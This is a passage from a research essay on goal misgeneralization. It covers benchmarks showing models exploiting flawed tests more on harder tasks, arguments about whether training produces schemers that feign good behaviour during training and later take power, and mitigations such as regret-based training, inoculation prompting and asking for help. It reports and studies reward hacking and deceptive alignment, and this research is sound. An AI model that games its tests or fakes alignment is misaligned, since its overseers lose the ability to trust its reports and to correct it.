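The rule that counted as simplest also depended on the training mixture. A transformer trained on order-1 and order-3 sequences did not clearly settle on any rule when given an order-2 sequence, although a two-symbol rule would have been the simplest that fit. Transformers learned the one-symbol rule even when order-1 sequences were a small share of the training data, but they struggled more to learn the three-symbol rule as that share rose. LSTMs, an older type of network, needed much more capacity than transformers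 to choose the correct order.

Deora and colleagues also tested GPT-4, which had not trained on a mixture they designed. They showed it strings of five to seven bits, with labels that fitted both "copy the first bit" and "take the majority of three particular bits". On a new string where the two rules disagreed, GPT-4's answers matched the first bit. When the examples contradicted the first-bit rule, its answers agreed more with the majority rule.

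Copying the first bit is simpler by almost any measure. It has a shorter description, takes less computation, and uses the most prominent position in the string. Using "copy the fourth bit" as the simple rule instead would help show how much position matters. The models in all of these experiments only predicted symbols, numbers or labels, so the experiments don't test step 3 of the easier-goal argument, which goes from simple functions to simple goals.

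### Harder tasks and flawed tests

Many language-model agents write programs or analyse data, and automatic tests check whether they have succeeded. If a test is flawed, an agent can sometimes pass it without doing the task. This is called reward hacking. It is not goal misgeneralization, because the reward is flawed. But a flawed test, like the mouse's either-or reward, can show whether agents favour the goal that is easier to execute.

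The gradient for an either-or reward suggests that agents should exploit a flaw more in hard tasks than in easy ones. Suppose exploiting the flaw succeeds 60% of the time, while doing the task succeeds 90% of the time when it is easy and 30% when it is hard. If an agent tries each equally often, its gradient towards exploiting the flaw is 0.25 × (0.6 − 0.9) = −0.075 in easy tasks and 0.25 × (0.6 − 0.3) = +0.075 in hard ones. An agent that can tell the tasks apart would therefore learn to exploit the flaw only in the hard ones, even without a simplicity bias, as with the bell and the cheese.

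Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models tasks such as searching logs and building data pipelines. Each step had a standard and a hard version with the same opportunities for exploitation. The hard version had more data, tighter limits and more hidden checks, so the median honest solution took 23 actions instead of 12. Every model exploited flaws more often in the hard version, and the average rate across models rose from 4.6% to 9.2%.

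| Model | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The increases for models that started near zero are too small to be significant individually, so Thaman relies on the pattern across all 13. The hard version also changed several things at once, including whether the agent can check its own work, which may affect exploitation independently of effort. When Thaman chained steps together, exploitation rose sharply at the fifth step, the first that the grader judged by criteria hidden from the agent. An agent may exploit a flaw because it can't tell whether an honest solution will pass, even if that solution would not take long.

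The training method made a larger difference than the difficulty of the tasks. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share their pretraining, but R1-Zero was then trained with reinforcement learning, while V3 was trained mainly to copy examples. On standard tasks, R1-Zero exploited flaws 13.9% of the time and V3 only 0.6%. Their later training differed in other ways too, so reinforcement learning may not be the only cause.

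Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, varied difficulty in a more controlled way. They gave five models three puzzles, each at five levels of difficulty, and planted shortcuts whose use they could detect automatically. They made the word game Wordle harder by allowing fewer guesses, the Tower of Hanoi by adding disks, and a sliding-tile puzzle by shuffling it more thoroughly. For most models and puzzles, use of the shortcuts rose steadily with difficulty. Adding disks makes the Tower of Hanoi take longer, so a model has more time to come across a shortcut. That could explain an increase there, but not in Wordle, where the harder levels allow fewer guesses.

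Roth and colleagues also varied how hard the shortcuts were to use, and models used the harder ones less. A model may take a while to find a shortcut even if using it is easy. In one experiment, models played ten games of Wordle in a row and could remember the earlier ones. They often needed several games to find the shortcut, but models that had used it once almost always used it again. Two of the five models never used it in this setting. Some of the shortcut use may have been innocent, because the instructions did not forbid looking at other files.

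Programming tasks provide similar evidence, but it is harder to interpret. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports that more of the models it tested tended to attempt exploitation on harder tasks. However, it measures difficulty by how much a task's reward varies, which successful exploitation could itself affect. In *SpecBench* (2026), exploitation increased with the size of the program an agent had to write. The paper attributes this more to the number of interactions between parts outgrowing the number of tests than to the difficulty of individual parts.

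*EvilGenie* (2025) found far more exploitation in ambiguous problems than in clear ones, though only nine of its problems were ambiguous. Models that solved more problems generally exploited flaws less. The paper could not rule out that these models would instead exploit flaws in harder tasks than those it included, and Thaman's results make that more plausible.

### How much reasoning an exploit takes

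These studies vary the difficulty of the task and count how often models exploit a flaw. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, instead measured how much reasoning each way of getting the reward takes. They trained some models on mathematics and programming problems with a planted flaw, and others on the same problems without it. The flaw either gave the model access to the answer or made the grader accept certain wrong answers.

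The models wrote out their reasoning before they answered. Wang and colleagues cut the reasoning off at various points, forced the model to answer at once, and calculated the average reward at each point. The model's score is the area under the curve of average reward against the fraction of reasoning completed. A model scores about 0.9 if it would earn the full reward from 10% of the way through its reasoning onward, and close to 0 if it would earn it only at the very end.

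Models that had learned to exploit a flaw could earn the reward after a small part of their reasoning, while other models needed most of theirs. In one mathematics experiment, the score rose sharply when a model started to exploit the flaw. The length of its written reasoning did not show the change, because the model kept producing plausible calculations it no longer needed.

The method rests partly on the assumption that exploiting a flaw takes less reasoning, since the experimenters chose flaws that were easy to exploit. The score also measures reasoning as a share of what the model writes, so a model that writes far more than it needs to will score high even if it is honest. Wang and colleagues warn that models also rely less on written reasoning when they answer multiple-choice questions.

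A further experiment varied how much effort the exploit required. The planted hint either gave the answer directly or required one, two or three steps of calculation. Models took longer to learn to use the hint when it required more steps, but in every version they eventually earned close to the full reward. One would expect this result if using the hint still succeeded more often than solving the problem.

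### A key with nothing to unlock

Language models can also be drawn to an object that earns no reward and doesn't make the task easier. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, a model with about 20 billion parameters, navigate small mazes. The model received each maze as text and chose one move at a time. When it needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded in all 100 attempts.

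The experimenters then removed the door but left the key. The model still picked up the key in 17% of attempts. Only about 3% of its moves were non-optimal, but 75% of those took it towards the key. That 75% should be compared with how often random mistakes would lead towards the key.

Another maze had two equally short routes to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of attempts. It reached the goal 71.4% of the time with the key present and 75.5% in matching mazes without it, a difference that could be due to chance. A preference for one side of the maze probably doesn't explain why the model favored the route with the key, because in other tests it did equally well when the experimenters rotated or reflected the mazes.

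This resembles the agent that hoarded keys after training in levels where keys were scarce. But that agent had learned the value of keys from its own rewards, while GPT-OSS-20B had not trained on these mazes. It more likely pursued the key because of its pretraining, since keys in stories and games usually serve a purpose. The experimenters' instructions also explained what keys and doors were, which may have led the model to treat the key as important.

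Simplicity does not explain the result well, because "go to the goal" is a shorter rule than "go to the goal, and pick up the key on the way", and a detour to the key adds steps in the maze without a door. Replacing the key with an equally visible object that has no familiar use, such as a pebble, would show whether the model goes to keys in particular or to anything that stands out in an otherwise empty maze.

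## Whether the intended goal is the simpler one

The intended goals in these experiments were short: reach the cheese, open the chests, solve the puzzle. Designers of very capable systems want something closer to "act in accordance with human values", which nobody can write down in a few lines. If training favours simple goals, such a system might end up with a simpler goal than the intended one. Much of the argument about this concerns scheming, which means behaving well in training only as a means to some later end.

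Scheming greatly increases the number of confounding goals. In the maze, a goal could be confounded with reaching the cheese only if it led to the same square. But a system that understands that it is in training, and that good behaviour will lead to its deployment, could behave well for the sake of almost anything it wants in the long run, whether stamps, paperclips or hydrogen.

### The case for a short, unintended goal

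Evan Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) sets out the pessimistic argument in detail. Hubinger assumes that training is hard and varied enough that a system can succeed only if it fully understands what the designers want. Three kinds of system then perform equally well. One has the intended goal built in. Another has a pointer, in effect "find out what the designers want and do that". The third is a schemer, which has an unrelated long-term goal and pleases the designers to get through training.

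1. Training settles on the simplest system that performs well, whatever path it takes to get there.
2. A system consists of a world model W, a planning procedure P and a goal G, and its description length is roughly K(W) + K(P) + K(G).
3. All three kinds of system need the same world model and planning procedure, so they differ only in K(G).
4. A built-in goal costs the full length of what the designers want, and a pointer costs whatever it takes to point accurately. A schemer needs only the shortest long-term goal there is.
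5. The first two costs grow with the complexity of what the designers want, while the schemer's cost stays fixed. If the intended goal is complex enough, training therefore produces a schemer.

A schemer also has to work out what the designers want, but Hubinger argues that this takes computation and not extra parameters. He concedes that schemers are slower as a result, so a preference for fast computation would count against them.

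Hubinger leans only slightly towards premise 1, and gives a second argument in case the path of training matters. Early in training, a system picks up rough proxies, such as an imperfect detector of gold coins. Correcting these proxies takes many small steps with diminishing returns. Once the system understands its training, however, a single change that made it care about gold coins for ever would improve its behaviour at once, because it would then have a reason to use everything it knows about the designers' wishes. This argument concerns ease of learning, so it could hold even if the schemer's goal were no shorter to describe.

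One critic doubted that the change is so small, because the system must already be able to plan far ahead and some proxies make no sense as long-term goals. "Start wrapping up this attempt", for example, is useful only near the end of a task. David Wheaton's *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* lists four properties that deceptive alignment depends on, beginning with goal-directed behaviour.

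### What a goal costs once the concept is there

Carlsmith thinks that schemers can probably have simpler goals, other things being equal, but that the difference may be very small. He also argues that reasoning about when to play along might take extra parameters, which would make premise 3 false, and that premise 5 does not apply if the designers want something simple, such as collecting gold coins. Hubinger agrees about premise 5, and is less worried about models trained only to predict text because he regards prediction as a simple objective.

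Carlsmith estimates the size of the difference from the number of parameters needed to represent a concept. Suppose that a trillion-parameter model uses at most 1% of its parameters to represent concepts as complex as honesty, and that it represents at least 10,000 of them. Each then takes at most a million parameters on average, so leaving honesty out of the goal would save at most about a millionth of the network. A schemer can't save even that much, because it needs the concept of honesty to pass as honest.

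The system already has the concepts, so only the length of the pointer to each one matters, as in the comparison of pleasure with *wabi-sabi*. The table shows how this can reverse a ranking. The million bits in the first row are Carlsmith's estimate at one bit per parameter, and the other bit counts are invented for illustration.

| Goal | Concept (bits) | Pointer (bits) | Cost without the concept | Cost with the concept |
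|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow instructions honestly | 1,000,000 | 14 | 1,000,014 | 14 |
| Obtain reward | 10,000 | 15 | 10,015 | 15 |
| Make as much hydrogen as possible | 1,000 | 20 | 1,020 | 20 |

Hydrogen is by far the shortest goal for a system that starts from nothing. For one that already has all three concepts, following instructions is 6 bits shorter than hydrogen, assuming the pointer to hydrogen is longer. That might be the case if training gives short labels to concepts that come up often. Carlsmith notes that any such advantage would go to both the intended goal and reward, since both are especially prominent in training.

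Simpler concepts could instead have shorter pointers. Carlsmith imagines a database that stores concepts in order of size, with pleasure as the 15th entry and *wabi-sabi* as the 125,355th. Looking up the first takes about 4 bits and the second about 17, so in such a system the ranking in the table would not reverse. But he sees no particular reason why a network should store its concepts this way.

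Even if the intended goal is simpler than the hydrogen goal, another goal that would motivate scheming might be simpler still, because a schemer can have any of a great many goals. Carlsmith considers this the best form of the simplicity argument. If the intended goal is entry 12,634 in the database and reward is entry 35,364, a goal that would motivate scheming might still be among the first 100. Its pointer would be about 7 bits shorter than the intended goal's.

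The probability of getting a schemer is the sum of the probabilities of all possible schemers. Suppose each goal has probability 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the length of its pointer, and the probabilities add up to 1. A 14-bit pointer gives the intended goal a probability of 1 in 16,384. If every other goal would lead to scheming, the odds in favour of some schemer are 16,383 to 1, even though each schemer may be less likely than the honest system. Every extra bit that scheming requires, for instance to make a goal long-term, halves these odds. Fourteen extra bits would make them about even, but nobody knows how many scheming requires.

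Whether a few bits matter depends on why training favours simplicity. The explanation Carlsmith finds most compelling is that a simpler algorithm frees parameters for other uses that earn reward. If that is the whole explanation, saving 7 or even 50 parameters out of a trillion would make almost no difference. But if each extra bit halves the probability of a solution, as Mingard and colleagues found for functions in small networks, a solution that is 7 bits simpler is 128 times as likely in a network of any size. Carlsmith does not assume that training works this way. His argument that the advantage is small is therefore convincing only if the first explanation is correct.

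### Cutting out the detour

A schemer reaches good behaviour by a detour, and a simplicity bias might remove it. In a forum exchange about this, one participant described the schemer's reasoning as a chain:

unintended goal → I should get high reward → behaviour that earns reward.

An agent may pursue high reward only as a means to an unintended goal. That goal takes some complexity to implement, so deleting it and making high reward the ultimate goal might make the system simpler, and would leave its behaviour unchanged. If the agent had instead reasoned from its unintended goal to "I should behave as the designers want", the same deletion would make that the ultimate goal and produce an aligned system.

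Another participant answered that the shortest description of the chain doesn't contain the middle step. A capable planner that wants hydrogen works out that it should earn reward, so its parameters need to specify only hydrogen and the planner. Deleting hydrogen means writing "get reward" in its place. With the figures in the table, this replaces a 20-bit pointer with a 15-bit one and saves 5 bits. If the pointer to hydrogen took only 10 bits, the replacement would add 5 bits. This answer seems right, and it means the question again depends on the relative lengths of the pointers.

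A third reply was that a pointer to reward is short only if the network's parameters already represent the reward function. The system might instead work out what earns reward in each new situation, and would probably do so better than any fixed representation could. But a critic of Hubinger's talk had noted that a schemer also needs a specification of the training objective to satisfy it. If that specification is part of the world model, a system that wants to satisfy the objective for its own sake can point to it too.

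The schemer's chain of reasoning also takes time to run. Over a million episodes, a schemer may have to reach the same conclusion a million times, while a system that pursues the conclusion directly does not. So a bias towards fast computation favours the direct system even when both systems have equally short descriptions.

Carlsmith notes that a strong simplicity bias is also in tension with the idea that scheming preserves a system's goals. If training keeps simplifying a system's goal, a wish for paperclips might drift into a wish for staples, and a system that foresaw this would have less reason to scheme. One participant in the exchange replied that the drift would end once the goal was as simple as possible, and that goals built from existing concepts might be simple enough to be stable from the start.

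### A pointer to the wrong thing

Even if training removes the detour, the system may end up pursuing reward instead of what the designers want. In the table these two goals differ by one bit, and slightly different numbers would reverse their order. When the reward is flawed, a system that seeks reward also scores higher than one that follows the designers' wishes, so training favours it for a reason unrelated to simplicity.

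Hubinger thinks it unlikely that a system would literally care about reward. "Reward" could mean the value of a mathematical function or the contents of certain transistors, and he expects either to be complex to specify in terms of the system's surroundings. He suggests pointers to people and other things the system already represents would be simpler. Designers could also separate the two goals by changing the recorded reward without changing the instructions.

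Pointers to people can go wrong too. Hubinger compares them to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees, which is usually, but not always, its mother. A system might learn to do whatever the person in a particular chair says, or whatever the head of the company says. Either rule works until someone else sits in the chair or takes over the company.

An accurate pointer takes more bits to specify when the model has many similar concepts. If a large model has 1,000 slightly different concepts of helpfulness, picking out the right one takes about 10 bits more than picking out the group. The optimistic case is therefore strongest for a goal that corresponds to one prominent concept. "Human values" may not be such a goal, since people disagree about what the term covers.

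### Counting goals

A related argument relies on the number of goals instead of their length. Many goals would lead a system to scheme, while only a few would make it behave well in training without scheming. So, other things being equal, one should expect training to produce a schemer.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Belrose and Pope reply with a parody of the counting argument, about a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so an astronomical number of functions fit the 992 examples and give wrong answers elsewhere. If counting functions were a good way to predict what a network learns, this one would almost certainly learn one of those functions, but in practice it learns to add.

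Networks can learn functions that fit the training data but fail on new examples. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded a network for failing on examples outside its training set. The network fitted the training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new examples. Ordinary training reached 98.5% accuracy on new examples, even though the bad solutions were nearby in parameter space.

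Defenders of the counting argument replied that the mistake in the parody is to count functions. Counting parameter settings or programs instead gives simple functions more weight and so predicts that networks generalize. One commenter therefore described counting and simplicity as "two sides of the same coin".

This reply saves the argument but bases it on weights instead of counting. A commenter on the other side asked what counting adds once each possibility has a weight. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, nearly all guesses about its bias are wrong, but one can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. Similarly, a long list of bad goals shows little until someone estimates how probable training makes each one. The parody therefore refutes the unweighted argument but not the 16,383-to-1 calculation, which weights each goal by its length.

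*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) makes a similar point with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns a random chord (a straight line between two points on a circle). The probability that the chord is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on whether one picks its endpoints, its distance from the center or its midpoint at random. A "random" chord has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to draw it, and the post argues that the same is true of a "random" goal.

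One reader objected that friendly goals would be rare in almost any reasonable space of goals unless someone deliberately built them in. The post's author replied with an example from biology. Of the DNA sequences that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny share might produce one with legs, yet evolution has produced legs repeatedly. The author still accepts that counting provides some evidence, but thinks this evidence is weaker the less the count reflects how designers actually train these systems. That seems better than concluding that counting provides no evidence, since someone who knew nothing about how training selects goals would have little reason to expect the intended one.

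Belrose and Pope also parody the simplicity argument. A network that memorizes its training examples could give the same answer to every other input, and a constant answer is simpler than addition. This parody is weaker because such a network needs the 992 correct answers, the constant answer and a way of telling when to use each, which together take more bits than a rule for addition.

They object more fundamentally to the separate "goal slot" in Hubinger's premise 2. They expect networks to learn many habits that depend on the situation, and regard a goal as a summary of the resulting behaviour. Even an explicit objective inside a system may not describe what the system does. They imagine a hospital planner that generates surgical plans and chooses the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, it might choose one in which the staff keep cleaning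 the operating room and never operate, but they would not expect it to blackmail the hospital's managers into cancelling surgery.

If they are right, K(G) has no clear meaning, which is a problem for both the pointer argument and the argument about schemers. One reply to their essay was that people do seem to have explicit goals. For example, someone buys a ticket to New York because they want to go there. Systems trained to carry out long plans might come to have explicit goals too, even if maze agents don't.

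### Which premises experiments can reach

Experiments on present systems most strongly support the idea that pretraining changes how simple a goal is to learn. When fine-tuned on bad medical advice, a model learned a general tendency to give bad advice more easily than one limited to medicine, as one would expect if it already had a broad concept to draw on. But that concept was harmful, so the result also shows that the goal that is simplest to learn from existing concepts need not be the intended one.

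Anthropic proposes a "persona selection model", in which a language model is like an author who can simulate many characters, including the assistant that users talk to. If this is right, training may select a character with a set of human motives rather than give the model a goal where it had none. Characters who want to be helpful are far more common in human writing than characters who want only hydrogen, which favours the optimistic case, but characters who pretend to be helpful are also common.

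The intended goal is simple to specify when it needs only a short pointer to something the agent already detects, but training won't necessarily use that pointer. For example, the mouse detected the cheese but often went to the corner.

Agents that run to the end of a CoinRun level or prefer yellow gems provide little evidence about scheming. They had no representation of being in training, so a long-term goal could not have given them a reason to behave well. A few misplaced coins were enough to correct the CoinRun agent, but this finding doesn't apply to a schemer, which would collect the misplaced coins too.

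Reward hacking in language models does not settle the matter, as Alex Mallen explains in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*. His model concerns which patterns of thought lead to actions that make training preserve those patterns. Three candidates do equally well: a pattern that seeks reward or continued influence for its own sake, a schemer, and a "kludge" of narrower aims, such as passing the tests and flattering the user. All three exploit a flawed reward whenever they can. Mallen expects that in deployment the schemer would look for ways to take power from people, but he thinks the kludge is unlikely to pursue such unfamiliar strategies competently. How often a model exploits flaws therefore can't show which of the three it contains.

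*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticises Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue that AI systems trained by present methods will have alien preferences, for offering no theory that data could refute. Hubinger's version is easier to test in principle. It predicts that making the intended goal more complex, while keeping everything else the same, will make schemers more likely. The pointer argument predicts no such change, provided that the system already has a concept for each intended goal and the pointers are about equally long. A fair test would need systems that can scheme and a way to detect schemers that doesn't rely on their behaviour in training.

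Even a clear result might not predict a system's later goals. Mallen says his model leaves out the effect of a system's own reflection, which he thinks might be the dominant cause of its motives. He also expects motives to change during deployment as systems gain better memory and communicate more with one another. A goal that was simple to specify at the end of training could then be replaced by one that the system reached by reasoning or picked up from other systems.

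## Making the intended goal easier than the confounding ones

According to Step 5 of the easier-goal argument, designers should make the intended goal easier than the confounding ones. Only their relative difficulty matters, so an agent will pursue a confounding goal that is easier than the intended one, even if the intended goal is easy. It can pursue a difficult intended goal if the confounding goals are harder or stop earning reward.

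For description length, the rule has an exact form. If each extra bit halves a goal's probability, then

odds of the intended goal = 2^(−L) / Σ_c 2^(−L_c),

where L is the length of the intended goal, L_c is the length of confounding goal c, and the sum covers every confounding goal that fits the training. Suppose the cheese takes 60 bits and the corner, the only confounding goal, takes 50. The odds are then 1,024 to 1 against the cheese. Shortening the cheese by 15 bits makes them 32 to 1 in its favour, and so does lengthening the corner by 15. Shortening both by 15 changes nothing.

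Other kinds of ease work the same way. With an either-or reward, a mouse that reaches the bell 90% of the time keeps drifting towards the bell even if the designers raise its success rate with the cheese from 30% to 60%. The drift reverses if they also put obstacles around the bell that cut the mouse's success rate there to 50%. When the goals coincide, brightening the whole picture makes the cheese easier to see, but also the corner.

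### Choosing an easier target

Some AI safety proposals replace "act in accordance with human values" with a narrower target. One such target is following instructions. Another is corrigibility, which means accepting correction and letting people change the system's goals or switch it off. The pointer argument gives a reason to expect these targets to be easier to learn, since a large model already has concepts of instructions and of the people who give them.

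The evidence for this is indirect, and confounding goals may benefit from the same concepts. For example, the goal "do whatever these people will approve of" also refers to the people who give the instructions. In the invented example with bit counts, following instructions honestly was only one bit shorter than obtaining reward, which makes it twice as likely. The robots that carried out a familiar task instead of the requested one also show that following instructions isn't always the easiest thing to learn.

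The main objection is that an easy target may not be the one the designers want. A system that only follows instructions will follow harmful ones, and it will serve whoever can give them. A corrigible system is safe only as long as people notice what needs correcting. One reply is that people can still correct a corrigible system, whereas a system pursuing a slightly wrong version of human values might resist correction. This is a reason to prefer the narrower target even if it isn't easier to learn.

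Honesty is a case where an easier target can lead to the harder one. Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if the agent considers it the most probable answer given its observations. A football referee whose linesmen are right 99% of the time can always be honest but will occasionally be wrong. Another referee, who mistakenly believes that his linesmen have taken bribes, may ignore their accurate report and honestly disallow a good goal. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, honest and truthful policies are the same for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations determine the answer. Greater capability doesn't obviously make following instructions the same as acting on human values, because a more capable system also carries out bad instructions more effectively.

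### Making the confounding goal fail in training

Designers can also add training situations in which pursuing the confounding goal earns less reward than pursuing the intended one. Each such situation makes the agent less likely to learn the confounding goal, as the few misplaced coins did in CoinRun. The share of such situations needed differs between environments. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three grid worlds, each with a fixed share of levels in which the two goals called for different behaviour. When the confounding goal was to reach a corner or to collect too many keys, agents misgeneralized when this share was below about 10%. When it was to reach a dish that usually held the cheese, about 1% was enough to prevent misgeneralization.

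This difference might be due to how easy each goal is to learn. The mouse has to locate a dish, just as it has to locate the cheese, while the corner is always in the same place. But the experimenters did not measure how easy each goal was to learn on its own.

If levels that separate the goals are rare, a training method can look for them. Minimax-regret training does this by using regret, which for a policy π in a level θ is

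G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ).

A policy's regret in a level is the best policy's expected return minus its own. Suppose a mouse always heads for the corner and earns nothing when the cheese is elsewhere, while the best policy would earn 0.9. If this happens in one maze out of a thousand, the mouse's average loss is only 0.0009, so ordinary training may not correct the behavior. But its regret in that one maze is 0.9. In minimax-regret training, an adversary selects the levels where the policy's regret is highest, and the policy trains on them. As long as the mouse ignores the cheese, its regret stays high in mazes with the cheese away from the corner, so the adversary will tend to keep selecting them.

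Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable will come within ε of the best possible return in deployment, whatever mixture of levels it meets there. This follows because a policy can see which level it is in, so a single policy can do as well as possible in every level, and the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε in every level, and therefore in any mixture of them.

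The theorem doesn't involve simplicity, and designers don't need to know the confounding goal to use it. It assumes that they can train the agent in every kind of level it will meet later, that the reward is correct in those levels, and that an adversary always finds the worst levels. With a weaker adversary, the guarantee worsens in proportion to the adversary's shortfall. If the policy sees only part of the level, the guarantee has to allow for the regret that no policy could avoid.

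Real methods only approximate this. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested one that stores levels with high estimated regret and regularly trains on them again, and a more advanced one that also randomly edits stored levels to create similar ones. With the cheese in the corner, every version they tried generalized correctly when 1% of the original levels separated the goals, while ordinary training failed at that share. When given the exact best return for each level, the editing method generalized correctly in all three grid worlds even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals.

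Designers usually don't know the best possible return, so the experimenters also tried estimating it as the highest return the agent had ever achieved in that level. With this estimate, the editing method did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests. Suppose a level has three chests and the agent has never opened more than one. The estimate treats one chest as the best possible result, so when the agent opens one, the estimated regret is zero, although the agent is missing two chests.

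The methods also struggled when levels that separated the goals were very rare, because the adversary could not select levels it had not found. The standard edits could not turn an ordinary level into one that separated the goals. With edits that could, the method prevented misgeneralization even when the original training levels included no such cases. Designers therefore need a way to generate situations where the confounding goal fails, but they don't have to name that goal.

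### Saying more about the goal

Designers can also describe the goal more fully, for instance in words. A sentence such as "go to the cheese, wherever it is" rules out the corner for anyone who understands it. For a policy that learns what to do with instructions during training, the question is how much the sentence adds to what the policy can already see. Information theory measures this as

I(A; L | O) = H(A | O) − H(A | O, L),

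where A is the right action, L the instruction and O the observation. The result is the uncertainty about the action that the instruction removes.

If the floor colour always reveals the task, the instruction adds no information about the task, however detailed it is. If two tasks are equally common in the same scene, the instruction adds one bit, but if one of them makes up 95% of the examples, it adds only 0.29 bits. Designers can therefore make an instruction more informative without changing its wording, by balancing the tasks within each scene. Balancing would also help with the main objection to richer specification, which is that policies may neglect their instructions. The robots followed their instructions well in scenes where nothing else distinguished the tasks.

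Adding an instruction only after training does much less. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambience always had a score of 3 or 4, and the others had 0, 1 or 2. In the test, the correlation was reversed. Telling the model at test time that reviews could have any score regardless of category made only a small difference. In another experiment, they trained a model to check users' solutions to mathematics problems. The solutions in the training data were always correct, and the model learned to agree with users. They tried seven test-time warnings that the user might be wrong, and even the best one reduced this tendency only slightly.

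### Keeping several goals in play

A system can keep several possible goals and let a person choose between them, instead of leaving the choice to inductive bias. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) tried this on the game of that name. The method compares training situations, both rewarded and unrewarded, with unlabelled pictures from the new levels, then looks for more than one reward function that explains the training rewards. It produced two, which corresponded to getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end.

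The method then showed a person one high-scoring picture for each hypothesis, and the person picked the one with the coin, which provided one bit of information. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps in the new levels, using the chosen hypothesis as its reward. Another version used no human input and maximized the average of the two hypotheses. The table shows how often each agent got the coin in 50,000 test levels.

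| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, choosing at random whether to jump | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| Average of both hypotheses | 65.4% |
| Hypothesis chosen by a person | 71.7% |

As the first row shows, an agent that has learned nothing about coins still gets more than half of them by moving right, so a raw success rate can be misleading. Standard training adds less than 4 percentage points to that baseline, while the best version of the new method adds about 16.

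The algorithm belongs to a company, Aligned AI, and the paper by Armstrong and colleagues doesn't describe it in enough detail for others to reproduce the result. The comparison also favours the new method, because its agent had extra training in the new levels that the standard agent didn't get. Giving a second agent the same extra training with "reach the end" as its reward would show how much of the gain came from familiarity with those levels.

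A more general limitation is that the intended goal has to be among the hypotheses, and more hypotheses take more answers to separate. One yes-or-no answer can separate two hypotheses, but a thousand need at least ten. A search that starts with simple hypotheses could also miss a complicated intended goal. Averaging also helps little when the goals conflict. An agent that can visit both the coin and the end of the level will do so, but if it has time for only one, the average gives it no reason to prefer the coin.

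An agent can also ask for help when it is uncertain. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained one CoinRun agent with the coin always at the end and a second agent, the supervisor, with the coin in random places. In the test, the first agent could hand control to the supervisor for a step whenever a measure of its uncertainty, such as the entropy of its action probabilities, passed a threshold. The researchers tested each threshold on 1,000 levels and compared methods that asked for help equally often.

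Asking for help always improved performance, but an agent that asked when it was uncertain about its next action usually asked too late. It rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle of a level. It asked most often at the far wall, after it had passed the coin and the level had not ended. Asking at random moments worked significantly better, probably because some of those requests came early enough to help.

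Trinh and colleagues then tried to detect unusual observations. This worked better than measuring uncertainty about actions, especially when the detector used the agent's internal activity instead of the raw image. But it did no better than asking at random.

A separate policy was trained in the test levels to decide when to ask for help, as a test of how much the other methods could be improved. When given the image, this policy asked in 11.4% of steps with the coin visible and never when the coin was absent. A version given only the agent's internal activity asked in 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it. It had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often lay. Both versions did far better than the other methods, which therefore had plenty of room for improvement.

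Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state probably doesn't represent the coin. Training a small classifier to locate the coin from that state would be a more direct test, since a policy may ignore information it has. The contrast with the maze-solving mouse is still plausible, because the mouse had to find cheese anywhere within a small region, so detecting cheese helped it earn reward, while the CoinRun agent could earn full reward without looking for the coin. If this is right, a little variety in training might help an agent ask for help at the right time, even if it isn't enough to correct the agent's goal.

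Asking for help limits the harm done by the confounding goal but leaves that goal as easy as before. It also takes up the supervisor's time, which the experiment did not count against the method. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later suggested this approach for cases where designers have no training levels that separate the goals and regret-based training therefore cannot work.

### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

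Inoculation prompting also applies the relative-ease rule. Suppose every training answer shows both a wanted trait and an unwanted one. The designers add a request for the unwanted trait to each training prompt and remove it after training. The rules "always show the unwanted trait" and "show it when asked" then fit the training data equally well. A pretrained model can already do many things when asked, so it needs to change very little to learn the second rule.

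Wichers's group and Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) developed the idea independently and published papers with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. Tan's group trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits. When each training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model almost never used Spanish on ordinary prompts, but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model still often used Spanish but almost never used capitals.

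Tan and colleagues propose an explanation that resembles gradient starvation. If the instruction raises the probability of answering in Spanish from 0.01 to 0.95, training's push towards Spanish falls from 0.99 to 0.05. The push towards capitals stays the same, because the instruction doesn't mention them.

An experiment with invented names supports this. Tan and colleagues first taught a smaller model that "Bob" answers in Spanish and "Alice" answers in capitals. They then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals. Adding "You are Bob" to the training prompts reduced how much the model learned to answer in Spanish, about as much as asking for Spanish directly did. "You are Alice" worked less well for capitals, and they could not explain why.

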